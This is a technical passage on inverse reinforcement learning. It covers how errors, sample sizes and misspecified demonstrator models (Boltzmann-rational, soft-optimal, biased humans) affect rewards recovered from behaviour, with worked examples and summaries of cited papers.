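Their method did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 5 from one of 10. If one of two actions is better by 1, an agent takes it 55 percent of the time at a temperature of 5 and 52.5 percent of the time at 10. The estimates improved when they allowed up to 40 demonstrations. Without the restriction on the weights, doubling both the weights and the temperature would have left the behavior unchanged, so no number of demonstrations could have distinguished the original values from the doubled ones.

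## Errors and sample sizes in recovering rewards from finite data

An observer with a finite record has only estimates of the action probabilities, and the recovery formula passes any errors in them on to the reward. Suppose an action's true probability is $p$ and the observer estimates $p+e$. The term $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$ is then off by

$$\lambda\log(p+e)-\lambda\log p \approx \frac{\lambda e}{p}.$$

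An error of 0.01 in the estimated probability of an action shifts the recovered reward by about $0.01\lambda$ if the true probability is 0.8, but by about $0.2\lambda$ if it is 0.05.

Estimating an action's probability $p$ by counting choices over $n$ visits to a state gives a typical error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so for a rare action the reward error is about $\lambda/\sqrt{np}$. Accuracy therefore depends on $np$, the expected number of times the action is observed, rather than on $n$ alone. Measuring the reward to within $0.1\lambda$ requires about 100 observations of the action. If one of two actions is worse by $10\lambda$, the agent chooses it about once in 22,000 visits, so 100 observations require about 2.2 million visits.

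In a shorter record the action may not appear at all, so its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is undefined. The gap can still be bounded from below. If an action is absent from $n$ visits, its probability is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence, so with two actions the gap is at least about $\lambda\log(n/3)$. This lower bound is $5.8\lambda$ for 1,000 visits, and each tenfold increase in data raises it by only $2.3\lambda$.

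Programs usually avoid infinite rewards by setting a minimum for the estimated probabilities. The experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, for example, keep them between 0.01 and 0.99. With two actions, this caps the estimated gap at $4.6\lambda$, so all larger gaps come out the same.

### How much one choice reveals

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions whose values differ by $d$, and the observer knows $\lambda$. The agent takes the better action with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-d/\lambda})$, which rises with $d$ at the rate $p(1-p)/\lambda$. A single choice has variance $p(1-p)$. The Fisher information about $d$, which is the squared rate divided by the variance, is therefore

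$$I(d) = \frac{\big(p(1-p)/\lambda\big)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda^2}.$$

After $n$ choices, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{nI(d)}=\lambda/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$.

At a fixed temperature, this error is smallest when the gap is zero and the agent chooses evenly. But an error of $0.1\lambda$ is large compared with a gap of $0.05\lambda$. The percentage error is smallest when $d^2I(d)=x^2p(1-p)$ is largest, where $x=d/\lambda$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $2/x+1-2p=0$, or $x(2p-1)=2$. The solution is $x\approx2.4$, at which the agent takes the better action about 92 percent of the time. The same ratio is best if the gap is fixed and the observer can choose among demonstrators with different temperatures, because $I(d)$ is then proportional to $x^2p(1-p)$.

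| Gap divided by $\lambda$ | Chance of the better action | Visits for a standard error of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 230 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 |

In the last row the observer can expect to see the worse action only once, so the formula is a rough guide there.

An observer who wants to measure a gap should therefore prefer a demonstrator who chooses the worse action about one time in twelve. The temperature that produces this error rate depends on the size of the gap, so no single temperature is best for an environment whose gaps differ. The Boltzmann-rational agent in the first two-state example has a gap of 0.5 in state 1 and 1.5 in state 2, whatever its temperature. The best temperature is about 0.21 for measuring the first gap and about 0.63 for the second.

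### When actions barely change what happens next

Converting log-odds into a reward can magnify the errors further. If the reward depends only on the state, the agent's log-odds reflect differences in where the actions lead. When those differences are small, the observer has to divide by a small number.

Take the two-state environment with states A and B and a state-only reward, but suppose each action takes the agent to the intended state with probability $q$ and to the other state otherwise. Aiming for A rather than B raises the chance of arriving in A from $1-q$ to $q$. If $\ell$ is the log-odds of aiming for A, then

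$$\lambda\ell = \gamma(2q-1)\big(v(A)-v(B)\big).$$

Both states offer the same two options, so the difference in value equals the difference in reward, and

$$r(A)-r(B) = \frac{\lambda\ell}{\gamma(2q-1)}.$$

At $q=0.55$ the factor $2q-1$ is 0.1, so an error in the log-odds causes an error in the reward ten times as large as it would if actions always worked.

Suppose the true reward difference is 2.77, with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, and the observer has 200 visits. If actions always work ($q=1$), the agent aims for A 80 percent of the time, and the standard error of the reward difference is 0.35. At $q=0.55$, the agent aims for A only 53 percent of the time, and the standard error is 2.8, about as large as the difference. The standard error grows eightfold instead of tenfold because log-odds are slightly easier to measure when choices are nearly even. Reducing it to 0.35 again would take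 64 times as many visits.

The rank condition for state-only rewards holds for every $q$ except 0.5, so it does not detect this. A better check is the smallest singular value $\sigma$ of the stacked matrix of differences $P_a-P_{a_0}$, excluding the one for the constant vector. Up to an additive constant, the error in $v$ is at most $\lambda/(\gamma\sigma)$ times the error in the log-odds. In the example, $\sigma=2(2q-1)$, which falls from 2 to 0.2 as $q$ goes from 1 to 0.55.

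Not knowing the dynamics adds further error. Cao and colleagues also suggest estimating transition probabilities as the fraction of times that an action in a state led to each next state. With 200 recorded actions and $q=0.55$, the standard error of $q$ is 0.035, so the observer would divide by an estimate of $2q-1=0.1$ with a standard error of 0.07. The estimate of $q$ would fall below 0.5 about 8 percent of the time, reversing the sign of the inferred reward difference.

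### Choosing what to estimate

If the reward may depend on the action, even a perfectly known policy is consistent with any choice of $v$. The error of a reward estimate is therefore defined only relative to a target reward chosen from the shaping class.

The choice of target reward also affects how much estimation errors grow. Consider the soft-optimal agent that stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, with deterministic transitions, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$. Suppose the observer knows the probabilities in A exactly but estimates the probability of staying in B as 0.19. If the target is the reward with $v=0$, the estimated reward is 0.051 too low for staying in B and 0.012 too high for leaving it. If the target is the reward under which staying earns zero, the observer computes $v(B)=-\log\pi(\text{stay}|B)/(1-\gamma)$, and dividing by $1-\gamma=0.5$ doubles the error in $\log\pi(\text{stay}|B)$.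 The estimated reward is then 0.115 too high for leaving B and 0.051 too low for leaving A, even though the probabilities in A are exact. At $\gamma=0.95$, the error in $v(B)$ would be 1.03 instead of 0.10.

Shaping doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the same environment, so an observer who only wants to make such comparisons can use $\lambda\log\hat\pi$ as the reward, where $\hat\pi$ is the estimated policy, without choosing a shaping term.

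### The least-squares reward

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* estimates the least-squares reward, weighted by the demonstrator's long-run frequencies. Its estimator first fits a policy $\hat\pi$ to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood, possibly with a complexity penalty. It then computes $\lambda\log\hat\pi$ and subtracts the closest shaping term under the same weights.

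The main theorem concerns a single trajectory of $N$ steps and assumes that:

- there are finitely many actions, and the observer knows $\gamma$ and $\lambda$;
- the demonstrator's path forgets its starting point at a geometric rate, with mixing time $\tau$, and $N$ is at least $2\tau$;
- every candidate policy gives each action a probability of at least $\alpha$;
- covering the set of candidate policies to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-D}$ of them, so that $D$ acts like a number of parameters.

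With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted mean squared error then satisfies

$$\|\hat r-r_{LS}\|^2 \lesssim \lambda^2\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+2\Big)\Big[\Delta+\frac{\tau\,C_N}{N}\Big].$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a numerical constant". $\Delta$ measures how poorly the best candidate policy fits the demonstrator, including that policy's penalty. It is zero if the true policy is a candidate and there is no penalty. $C_N$ is $D$ plus $\log(1/\delta)$, up to logarithmic factors in $N$ and $1/\alpha$ and a term for the starting distribution. If $\Delta$ is zero, halving the typical reward error takes about four times as much data.

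The discount factor does not appear in this bound. Subtracting the closest shaping term is an orthogonal projection, which can't lengthen a vector, so the error in the reward is never larger than the error in $\lambda\log\hat\pi$. In the example with the misestimated probability in B, the least-squares reward has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.011, while the reward that sets staying to zero has an error of 0.050 under the same weights.

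The weights also keep rare actions from dominating the error. With finitely many states and a separate count for each action, an action of probability $p$ in state $s$ has an expected squared error of about $\lambda^2(1-p)/(n_sp)$, where $n_s$ is the number of visits to $s$. Multiplying by the pair's long-run frequency, about $pn_s/N$, gives $\lambda^2(1-p)/N$. The total over all pairs is $\lambda^2|S|(|A|-1)/N$, however rare some actions are. The overall error can therefore be small even when the reward of a rare pair is far off. For example, if a pair makes up one in 22,000 steps, its reward is wrong by $10\lambda$, and every other reward is exact, the root-mean-square error is only about $0.07\lambda$.

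With continuous states, the rate depends on the smoothness of the action values. Suppose the state has $m$ coordinates between 0 and 1, each $Q(\cdot,a)$ has smoothness $k$ (roughly, $k$ bounded derivatives), and the values of different actions in a state differ by a bounded amount. If the observer fits the policy with a suitable sparse neural network, the squared reward error is of order

$$\Big(\frac{\lambda^2|A|\tau}{N}\Big)^{2k/(2k+m)}$$

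up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term. With $k=2$ and two coordinates, halving the typical error takes 8 times as much data. With ten coordinates, it takes 128 times as much.

The paper also proves a minimax lower bound of the same order in $N$, $\lambda$ and $|A|$, assuming that the density of the next state stays between two positive limits. For any estimator, some smooth policy makes the expected squared error at least this large once $N is big enough. The bound applies to estimating $\lambda\log\pi$, either alone or with a shaping term that is fixed in advance. The least-squares reward's shaping term depends on the unknown policy, so the bound doesn't strictly rule out a faster rate for that reward.

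The exact projection used so far requires the transition probabilities and the long-run frequencies. For an observer who knows neither, the paper gives a computable version that uses a second, independent trajectory of the same length. It represents functions of the state with a limited number of basis functions and solves the least-squares equations step by step as it processes the trajectory. The equations contain products of two expectations over the next state, and a single recorded transition cannot give an unbiased estimate of these products. The algorithm therefore tracks auxiliary quantities with larger step sizes and updates the main solution more slowly.

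Its error bound adds three terms to the policy error. The first comes from the limited basis and shrinks as the basis grows. The second comes from using $\hat\pi$ in place of $\pi$ inside the equations. It carries a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 160,000 at $\gamma=0.95$, and a constant that can grow with the number of basis functions. The third comes from the step-by-step solution and falls as $1/\sqrt N$. These are worst-case limits and actual errors may be far smaller, but the independence from the discount factor holds only for the exact projection.

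### Weights on known features

If the reward is a weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi$ of $K$ known features and no combination of them is a shaping term, the weights are unique and the observer doesn't have to choose a target. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies this case for the estimator that minimizes the maximum-causal-entropy dual objective. It assumes $n$ independent demonstrations of $T$ steps, no discounting, and bounded features and weights. The demonstrator need not be soft-optimal for any weights. The target $\theta_*$ is the weight vector that minimizes the dual objective with unlimited data.

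The theorem measures errors using the curvature matrix $H$ of the dual objective at $\theta_*$, with $\|u\|_H^2=u^\top Hu$. Once $n$ passes a certain threshold, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_*\|_H^2 \lesssim \frac{K_{\text{eff}}\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{B^2\log^2(1/\delta)}{h\,n^2}.$$

Here $B$ bounds the size of the feature totals and $h$ is the smallest curvature in any direction. The effective dimension is $K_{\text{eff}}=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma H^{-1})$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the demonstrator's feature totals. The threshold rises as $h$ or $\lambda$ falls, so the guarantee requires more data before it applies when behavior carries little information about some direction.

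The estimated weights come from matching feature totals, so their error is roughly $H^{-1}$ times the error in the totals. The relation would be exact if the dual objective were quadratic. The proof shows that it holds approximately near $\theta_*$ because the curvature's rate of change is at most a fixed multiple of the curvature itself.

The fitted policy improves at the same rate. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much its distribution over trajectories differs from the demonstrator's. This divergence is at most a constant multiple of the best achievable divergence plus a term of order $1/n$. Earlier guarantees for the excess loss were of order $1/\sqrt n$. When the model is correct and transitions are deterministic, $K_{\text{eff}}=\lambda K$, and the expected divergence is approximately $K/(2n)$ by the classical large-sample approximation. With $K=10$ features and $n=1{,}000$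 demonstrations, it is about 0.005, regardless of the temperature or horizon.

Errors in the weights can differ greatly even when the rate is the same. Suppose an agent in the two-state environment earns $\theta$ for each step in A, with deterministic transitions and no discounting, and each demonstration contains ten choices that affect a later reward. The agent moves to A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta/\lambda})$, and the standard error of the weight estimated from $n$ demonstrations is $\lambda/\sqrt{10n\,p(1-p)}$, the formula for a single gap with $10n$ choices. With 100 demonstrations and $\lambda=1$, the standard error is 0.08 at $p=0.8$ and about 1.0 at $p=0.999$. In the curvature norm, the expected squared error is 0.01 in both cases because the norm, as with the least-squares reward, gives little weight to what the demonstrator seldom reveals.

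For correct models with deterministic transitions, the paper proves that no estimator can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Even if the weights are known to lie in an arbitrarily small neighborhood, once $n$ is large enough, every estimator has a squared error of order $\lambda K/n$ or more with probability at least 1/2 for some weights in that neighborhood.

With random transitions, $K_{\text{eff}}$ can be much larger than $\lambda K$, because luck makes the feature totals vary without making them more informative. In the example with $\theta=2.77$, $K_{\text{eff}}$ rises from 1 to about 102 if each action works with probability 0.55. With 100 demonstrations, matching the totals then gives a standard error of 6.4, while fitting the recorded actions by maximum likelihood gives 0.64. The totals count only how often the agent was in A, which depends mostly on luck here, but the recorded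 actions show where it was trying to go. According to the paper, maximum likelihood should close this gap more generally when the model is correct, but the likelihood objective can be non-convex when transitions are random.

### Fixing an average reward in each state

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* picks its target by fixing an average of the rewards in each state:

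$$\sum_a\mu(a|s)\,r(s,a) = g(s),$$

where the analyst supplies the weights $\mu$ and the averages $g$. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor action. Equal weights with $g=0$ make the rewards in each state add up to zero. For the agent that moves to A with probability 0.8 from either state, this gives a reward of 0.69 for each action that leads to A and $-0.69$ for each action that leads to B.

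The method, GenPQR, first trains a classifier to predict the action from the state, which gives $\hat\pi$. It then solves

$$Q(s,a) = \lambda\log\hat\pi(a|s)-g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'}\mu(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where the expectation is over the next state $s'$. This is ordinary policy evaluation, for an agent that follows $\mu$ and receives the reward $\lambda\log\hat\pi-g$. Standard regression can solve it by repeatedly predicting the current reward plus the discounted value from the previous round. The estimated reward is $\hat r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_b\mu(b|s)Q(s,b)+g(s)$.

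If $E_Q$ is the error from solving the equation for $Q$, and all errors are root-mean-square over the distribution of the recorded data, the paper proves that

$$\|\hat r-r\| \le \sqrt{C_\mu}\,\Big[E_Q+\Big(1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt C}{1-\gamma}\Big)\lambda\,\|\log\hat\pi-\log\pi\|\Big].$$

$C_\mu$ is the largest ratio of $\mu(a|s)$ to $\pi(a|s)$. $C$ is $C_\mu$ times two other ratios, which compare the states in the data with those an agent following $\mu$ would visit in the long run. If $\mu$ is the demonstrator's own policy and the data come from its long-run distribution, both constants are 1 and the policy error is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $\mu$ puts all its weight on an anchor action that the demonstrator takes 1 percent of the time, $C_\mu$ is at least 100 and the whole bound is at least ten times as large.

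The bound for repeated regression also assumes that the true and estimated policies both give every action a probability of at least $p_{\min} > 0$, and that the regression model can nearly represent each round's target. The error then falls as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded transitions, except for the part caused by the regression model's inability to represent the targets exactly. The part of the error due to estimating the policy has an extra factor of $1/\sqrt{p_{\min}}$, which is about 150 if the least likely action has a probability of 1 in 22,000.

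The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method by Geng and colleagues. DeepPQR estimates part of its solution using only transitions in which the demonstrator took the anchor action. The environment has five-dimensional states, five actions and $\gamma=0.9$, and the anchor action's true reward is zero. Each trajectory has ten steps, and each result is an average over 100 runs. Both methods start from the same policy estimate.

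| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | Mean squared error, DeepPQR | Mean squared error, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is largest when few transitions use the anchor action. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 actions, only about 800 transitions used it, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

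In a separate comparison with 1,000 trajectories, using $\log\hat\pi$ directly as the reward gave an error of 3.40, while GenPQR with the same policy estimate gave 0.63. The two rewards predict behavior equally well, so most of the difference comes from the normalization. The choice of regression method also mattered. With a better policy estimate, GenPQR had an error of 0.37 using neural networks and 1.07 using boosted trees.

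A final experiment, in an environment with 20 actions, estimated $g$ from data. One sample contained behavior without rewards, and another contained states and noisy rewards without actions. The second sample gives the average reward in each state under the demonstrator's policy, so the analyst can set $\mu=\pi$. With 100 trajectories in the second sample, this normalization did no better than the anchor (an error of 0.45 against 0.44), but with 5,000 the error fell to 0.21. With the true $\pi$ and $g$ the error was 0.10, so nearly half of the 0.21 came from the regressions. In all these tests the normalization was correct by construction.

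### Estimating the whole set of rewards

Another way to avoid choosing a target is to estimate the entire set of compatible rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* contrasts its results with a line of work by Metelli and colleagues on this approach. They study how many samples it takes when the observer can query a simulator for a transition from any state and action, and they prove corresponding lower bounds.

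If an optimal demonstrator has one best action in each state, a single visit to the state reveals it, so there are no small action probabilities to estimate. The transition probabilities of the other actions are still uncertain, and the inequalities that define the set of compatible rewards depend on them. More data makes the boundaries of this set more precise but doesn't shrink it to a shaping class.

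### Nearly equal policies with opposite rewards

The bounds above limit the absolute error in the reward, but a small absolute error can still reverse the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate compare rewards by removing the effects of shaping and successor redistribution, rescaling what is left to length 1, and halving the distance between the results. The final distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

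They prove that under any continuous behavior model, including the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models, a small error in the policy can lead to a large error in the reward by this measure. For any tolerance on the policy, however small, there are two rewards at distance 1 whose policies are within that tolerance of each other.

The reason is that if a reward $r$ doesn't make all policies equally good, then $cr$ and $-cr$ rank policies in opposite orders for any positive number $c$. But as $c$ shrinks, the soft-optimal policies for both rewards approach the uniform policy, which is soft-optimal for zero reward. If a soft-optimal agent in the first two-state example, with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1/2$, earned 0.01 instead of 1 for staying in state 2, it would stay there 50.3 percent of the time. If it lost 0.01, it would stay 49.7 percent of the time. An observer would need about 100,000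 visits to state 2 for the observed frequency of staying to be two standard errors from an even split.

A nearly uniform policy thus shows that the reward differences are small relative to $\lambda$ but gives little information about their direction. For a single choice between two actions, establishing which is better takes about $16(\lambda/d)^2$ visits by the same standard. Getting the direction wrong is harmless if the stakes really are small, but it does harm if someone scales up the inferred reward and optimizes it, or if the demonstrator is very noisy and the rewards are large in units that matter.

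Skalse and Abate note that their proof uses only rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. They suggest excluding rewards below a minimum size, or normalizing all rewards. For the single choice, if the observer knows the gap is at least $0.1\lambda$, about 1,600 visits are enough to find its sign.

Requiring a minimum size does not help at the other extreme, where the agent hardly ever makes a mistake. The second reward in the earlier example has the same optimal policy as the true one but reverses the order of "always stay" and "always switch". Multiplying both rewards by 20 gives a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\lambda=1$ gaps of 10 and 30 in the two states under the true reward, and 30 and 10 under the second. Under either reward, the agent departs from the best action at most about once in 22,000 visits to a state, and no action probability differs between the two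 policies by more than 0.00005. Fixing the length of the reward at a moderate multiple of $\lambda$ excludes both extremes, but the observer then has to know that length.

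## What happens when the demonstrator follows a different rule than assumed

The two random models leave the same ambiguity, but an observer can't use one in place of the other, because they generally assign different rewards to the same policy. Suppose the observer inverts a policy under each model and picks the same state values both times. The two recovered rewards then differ by

$$r_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-r_{\text{Boltzmann}}(s,a) = \lambda\max_b\log\pi(b|s).$$

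The difference depends only on the state. It is zero where the agent always takes the same action, and it is lowest, at $-\lambda\log|A|$, where the agent chooses uniformly. The Boltzmann reading therefore assigns relatively more reward to states where the agent chooses almost uniformly.

The two readings are equivalent exactly when this difference is a shaping term. A shaping term that does not depend on the action requires a potential whose expected next value is the same for every action. Under the rank condition for state-only rewards, only constant potentials have this property, so the readings agree only if the most likely action has the same probability in every state. This holds for the agent that stays with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B.

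The two models imply different rewards for the Boltzmann-rational agent that switches out of state 1 with probability 0.622 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.818. An observer who assumes this agent is soft-optimal infers a reward that is 0.27 too high in state 2 relative to state 1. The inferred reward gives the correct best policy but misranks two others. "Always switch" and "stay in state 1, switch in state 2" are equally good under the true reward, but "always switch" scores higher under the inferred reward because it spends more time in state 2.

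### A choice between X and Y

Assuming the wrong rule can also lead to a wrong conclusion about which policy is best. Suppose an agent makes two choices, with no discounting and $\lambda=1$. It first goes to X or Y, and neither move earns a reward. At X it then chooses between rewards of 1 and 0, and at Y both options give 0.9. The best policy is to go to X and choose the reward of 1, which is 0.1 more than the agent can get at Y.

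The soft value of X is $\log(e^1+e^0)\approx1.31$, and the soft value of Y is $\log(2e^{0.9})\approx1.59$. A soft-optimal agent therefore goes to Y 57 percent of the time, because it can vary its choice there without losing reward. The log-odds of going to Y are 0.28, which an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality mistakes for the amount by which Y's optimal value exceeds X's.

| Demonstrator | Goes to Y | Read as Boltzmann-rational | Read as soft-optimal |
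|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 48% | X better by 0.10 | X better by 0.48 |
| Soft-optimal | 57% | Y better by 0.28 | X better by 0.10 |

The opposite mistake, treating a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator as soft-optimal, exaggerates the advantage of X almost fivefold and can also reverse the inferred ranking of X and Y. If both options at Y gave 1.1, a Boltzmann-rational agent would go to Y slightly more often, but an analyst who assumed soft-optimal behavior would infer that X was better by 0.28.

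The rewards inferred under the two behavior models differ by at most $\lambda\log|A|$ per step, so an observer who plans with the wrong one loses at most $\lambda\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$ in total discounted reward. For a fixed reward, this bound shrinks to zero as the demonstrator becomes less random.

Any policy that gives every action positive probability fits both models perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show which reading is right. Changing the environment can help distinguish them. Suppose X kept only the option worth 1 and Y kept only one of its two options. A soft-optimal agent would no longer gain variety by going to Y and would go to X 52 percent of the time, whereas the Boltzmann reading predicts that the agent would still go to Y 57 percent of the time.

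### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which wrong assumptions about the demonstrator's rule are harmless. Suppose a demonstrator with reward $r$ follows rule $g$, but the observer assumes rule $f$. The observer sees the policy $g(r)$ and infers a reward $r'$ for which $f(r')=g(r)$. The error is harmless if, for every possible $r$, every such $r'$ is equivalent to $r$. They also require that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ produces, and that the observer would infer a reward equivalent to $r$ if the demonstrator did follow $f$.

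Two rewards are equivalent in a strict sense if they rank all policies the same way, and in a weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong temperature | Any rule that gives every action positive probability and makes the optimal actions the most likely |
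| Soft-optimal | A wrong temperature | Any rule whose policy is always soft-optimal for some reward with the same optimal policies |
| Optimal | None | None |

The longer 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate states these results as Theorems 56 to 59, except for the condition that preserves the optimal policies under the soft-optimal model, which it gives without a formal theorem. The results follow because $f$ tolerates $g$ only if a demonstrator who follows $g$ always acts like one who follows $f$ with an equivalent reward. Rewards that rank policies the same way differ by shaping, successor redistribution and scale. Only scale changes a random demonstrator's policy, and it has the same effect as a wrong temperature. The true temperature may depend on the reward, as long as it is the same in every state.

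The Boltzmann inversion gives an advantage of zero to the most likely action in each state and a negative advantage to the others. It therefore meets the weaker standard of finding the optimal actions whenever the demonstrator is most likely to choose them, whatever formula produced the probabilities. Soft-optimal demonstrators don't satisfy this condition, as the choice between X and Y shows.

An epsilon-greedy demonstrator does meet this condition if it splits its choices evenly between tied actions. In the first two-state example with $\varepsilon=0.4$, this agent takes the better action 80 percent of the time in both states. Assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator with $\lambda=1$ therefore gives an inferred gap of 1.39 in each state, although the true gaps are 0.5 and 1.5. The inferred reward yields the correct optimal policy, but it assigns equal value to "always stay" and "always switch",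 which actually earn 1 and 0.

The optimal model is not robust to any misspecification because it predicts only the set of optimal actions. Two rewards with the same optimal actions already produce the same behavior under it, so if the demonstrator follows a different rule, an observer who assumes the model must confuse rewards that have different optimal actions. An observer who took the model literally would also conclude from watching any random demonstrator that every action is optimal, since the demonstrator uses them all.

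### A wrong discount factor

A wrong temperature is the only error that preserves the ranking, so the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy models are not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate extend this result to the weaker standard and to nearly any behavior model. If shaping the reward doesn't change a model's predictions, the model is not robust to a wrong discount factor unless the agent's actions have no effect on the next state. If successor redistribution doesn't change a model's predictions, the model is not robust to wrong transition probabilities.

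If an observer assumes a discount factor of $\gamma'$ when the true one is $\gamma$, they subtract $\gamma'V(s')$ in the recovery formula instead of $\gamma V(s')$. This adds $(\gamma-\gamma')V(s')$ to a correct reward for arriving in $s'$. Since the observer can choose any $V$, even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce an arbitrarily large bonus or penalty.

The Boltzmann-rational agent in the first two-state example has a discount factor of 0.5. If the observer assumes 0.6 and sets $V=(0,20)$, the recovered reward contains a penalty of $0.1\cdot20=2$ for each arrival in state 2. At the true discount factor, the best policy for this reward is to stay in state 1 and leave state 2, the opposite of what the agent wants. A smaller $V$ would do less harm, but the demonstrations give no basis for choosing one $V$ over another. The observer could avoid the problem by planning in the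 same environment with the wrong discount factor of 0.6, which would make the agent's most frequent actions optimal again.

Both standards count an inferred reward as either right or wrong. The stricter one treats any difference in the ranking as a failure, even if it only reverses two policies that are almost equally good. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate therefore also measure the size of the error, on their scale from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite ranking. A random model keeps the error within 0.1 exactly when the demonstrator always acts as the model predicts for a slightly altered reward. Not counting changes in shaping, redistribution and scale, the length of the alteration may be at most about 20 percent of the length of the reward with its shaping removed. Experiments are useful because it is hard to tell from this condition whether a particular human bias is acceptable.

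### Simulated demonstrators with known biases

Measuring the error in an inferred reward requires knowing the true reward. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated demonstrators with known rewards and biases. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some overestimated their chances of good outcomes, and others overestimated their control over random events.

The main test used 20 random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate rewards. The observer saw up to 30 actions and computed the exact probability of each reward by Bayes' rule. The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward, so lower is better. An observer who learned nothing would treat all 64 rewards as equally likely and score 4.16.

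Observers who assumed a noisy but unbiased demonstrator with $\lambda=0.1$ did far worse than those who knew the bias. They could even do worse than an observer who ignored the demonstrations, because the model treats mistakes as independent random errors. A demonstrator who repeats the same mistake can therefore lead the observer to assign the true reward a probability near zero.

In one gridworld, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because a larger one farther away is beyond its planning horizon. The observer assumes the agent considered both rewards and infers that the distant one can't be much larger than the near one.

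In many cases, an observer who knew the type of the demonstrator's bias but assumed the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed unbiased noise. Observers who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed number of planning steps, also did better than they did with the unbiased model.

Biased behavior can be more informative than optimal behavior when the observer knows the rule behind it. In a driving simulation, a car merged into a lane while its planner looked 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The observer knew the planning horizon and had to infer which of four rewards, each with a different weight on speed, the driver was following. The observer's log loss was 0.69 for the most short-sighted driver and 1.383 for the most far-sighted one, compared with 1.386 for an observer who learned nothing. The far-sighted driver behaved much the same under all four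 rewards, while the short-sighted one drove off the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed.

Chan and colleagues call the noisy agent in these tests Boltzmann-rational, but it is neither Boltzmann-rational nor soft-optimal in the sense used so far. It plans with the values of its own noisy policy and no entropy bonus. In the choice between X and Y, it would expect 0.73 from X, where it sometimes picks the worthless option, and 0.9 from Y, so it would go to Y 54 percent of the time. From that rate, an observer using the Boltzmann-rational formula would infer that Y is better by 0.17, while one using the soft-optimal formula would infer that X is better by 0.21. Anyone who applies a published method therefore needs to check its equations as well as the name of its model.

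### How well the models predict people

Experimenters can't choose a person's biases, but they can give people a task with a known reward and check a model's predictions. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, did this with recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They predicted each action from what the player had done so far, using three kitchen layouts and episodes of about three minutes.

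The soft-optimal model, which they call "Boltzmann rationality" and use with a temperature of 0.1, predicted people's actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. They attribute this to habits. Someone who has taken the longer route to work for four days will probably take it on the fifth, but the soft-optimal model gives the longer route the same low probability every day.

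An alternative model assumes that a person picks a whole policy at random, with better policies more likely, and then keeps to it. The probability of a policy is proportional to the exponential of its expected reward divided by $\lambda$, weighted by a prior that favors consistent choices. After a player makes a few mistakes, the model predicts that the player will repeat them. In a cooking game, it predicted people's play almost as well as a model trained directly on recordings of other people in the same kitchens.

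The comparison with random guessing makes the soft-optimal model look worse than it is, because most recorded actions were doing nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed those actions, the model's predictions improved, though the alternatives still did better. They argue that a rule that can't explain behavior under a known reward can't recover an unknown one. This is too strong as a general claim, since the Boltzmann model recovers the optimal policy from epsilon-greedy behavior that it describes badly, and they didn't infer any rewards from the recordings. But habits are a serious problem for inference, because they can make a suboptimal action the most frequent one, and then the model fails to recover even the optimal policy.

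*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tested whether a flexible reward could make up for a wrong rule. The researchers fitted several reward parameters, a temperature, a rate of random choices and a discount factor to a simulated driver with limited attention. The best fit was much noisier than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The mismatch was visible because the reward had few parameters. A separate reward for every state and action would have perfectly fit any policy that used every action, which would have hidden the error.

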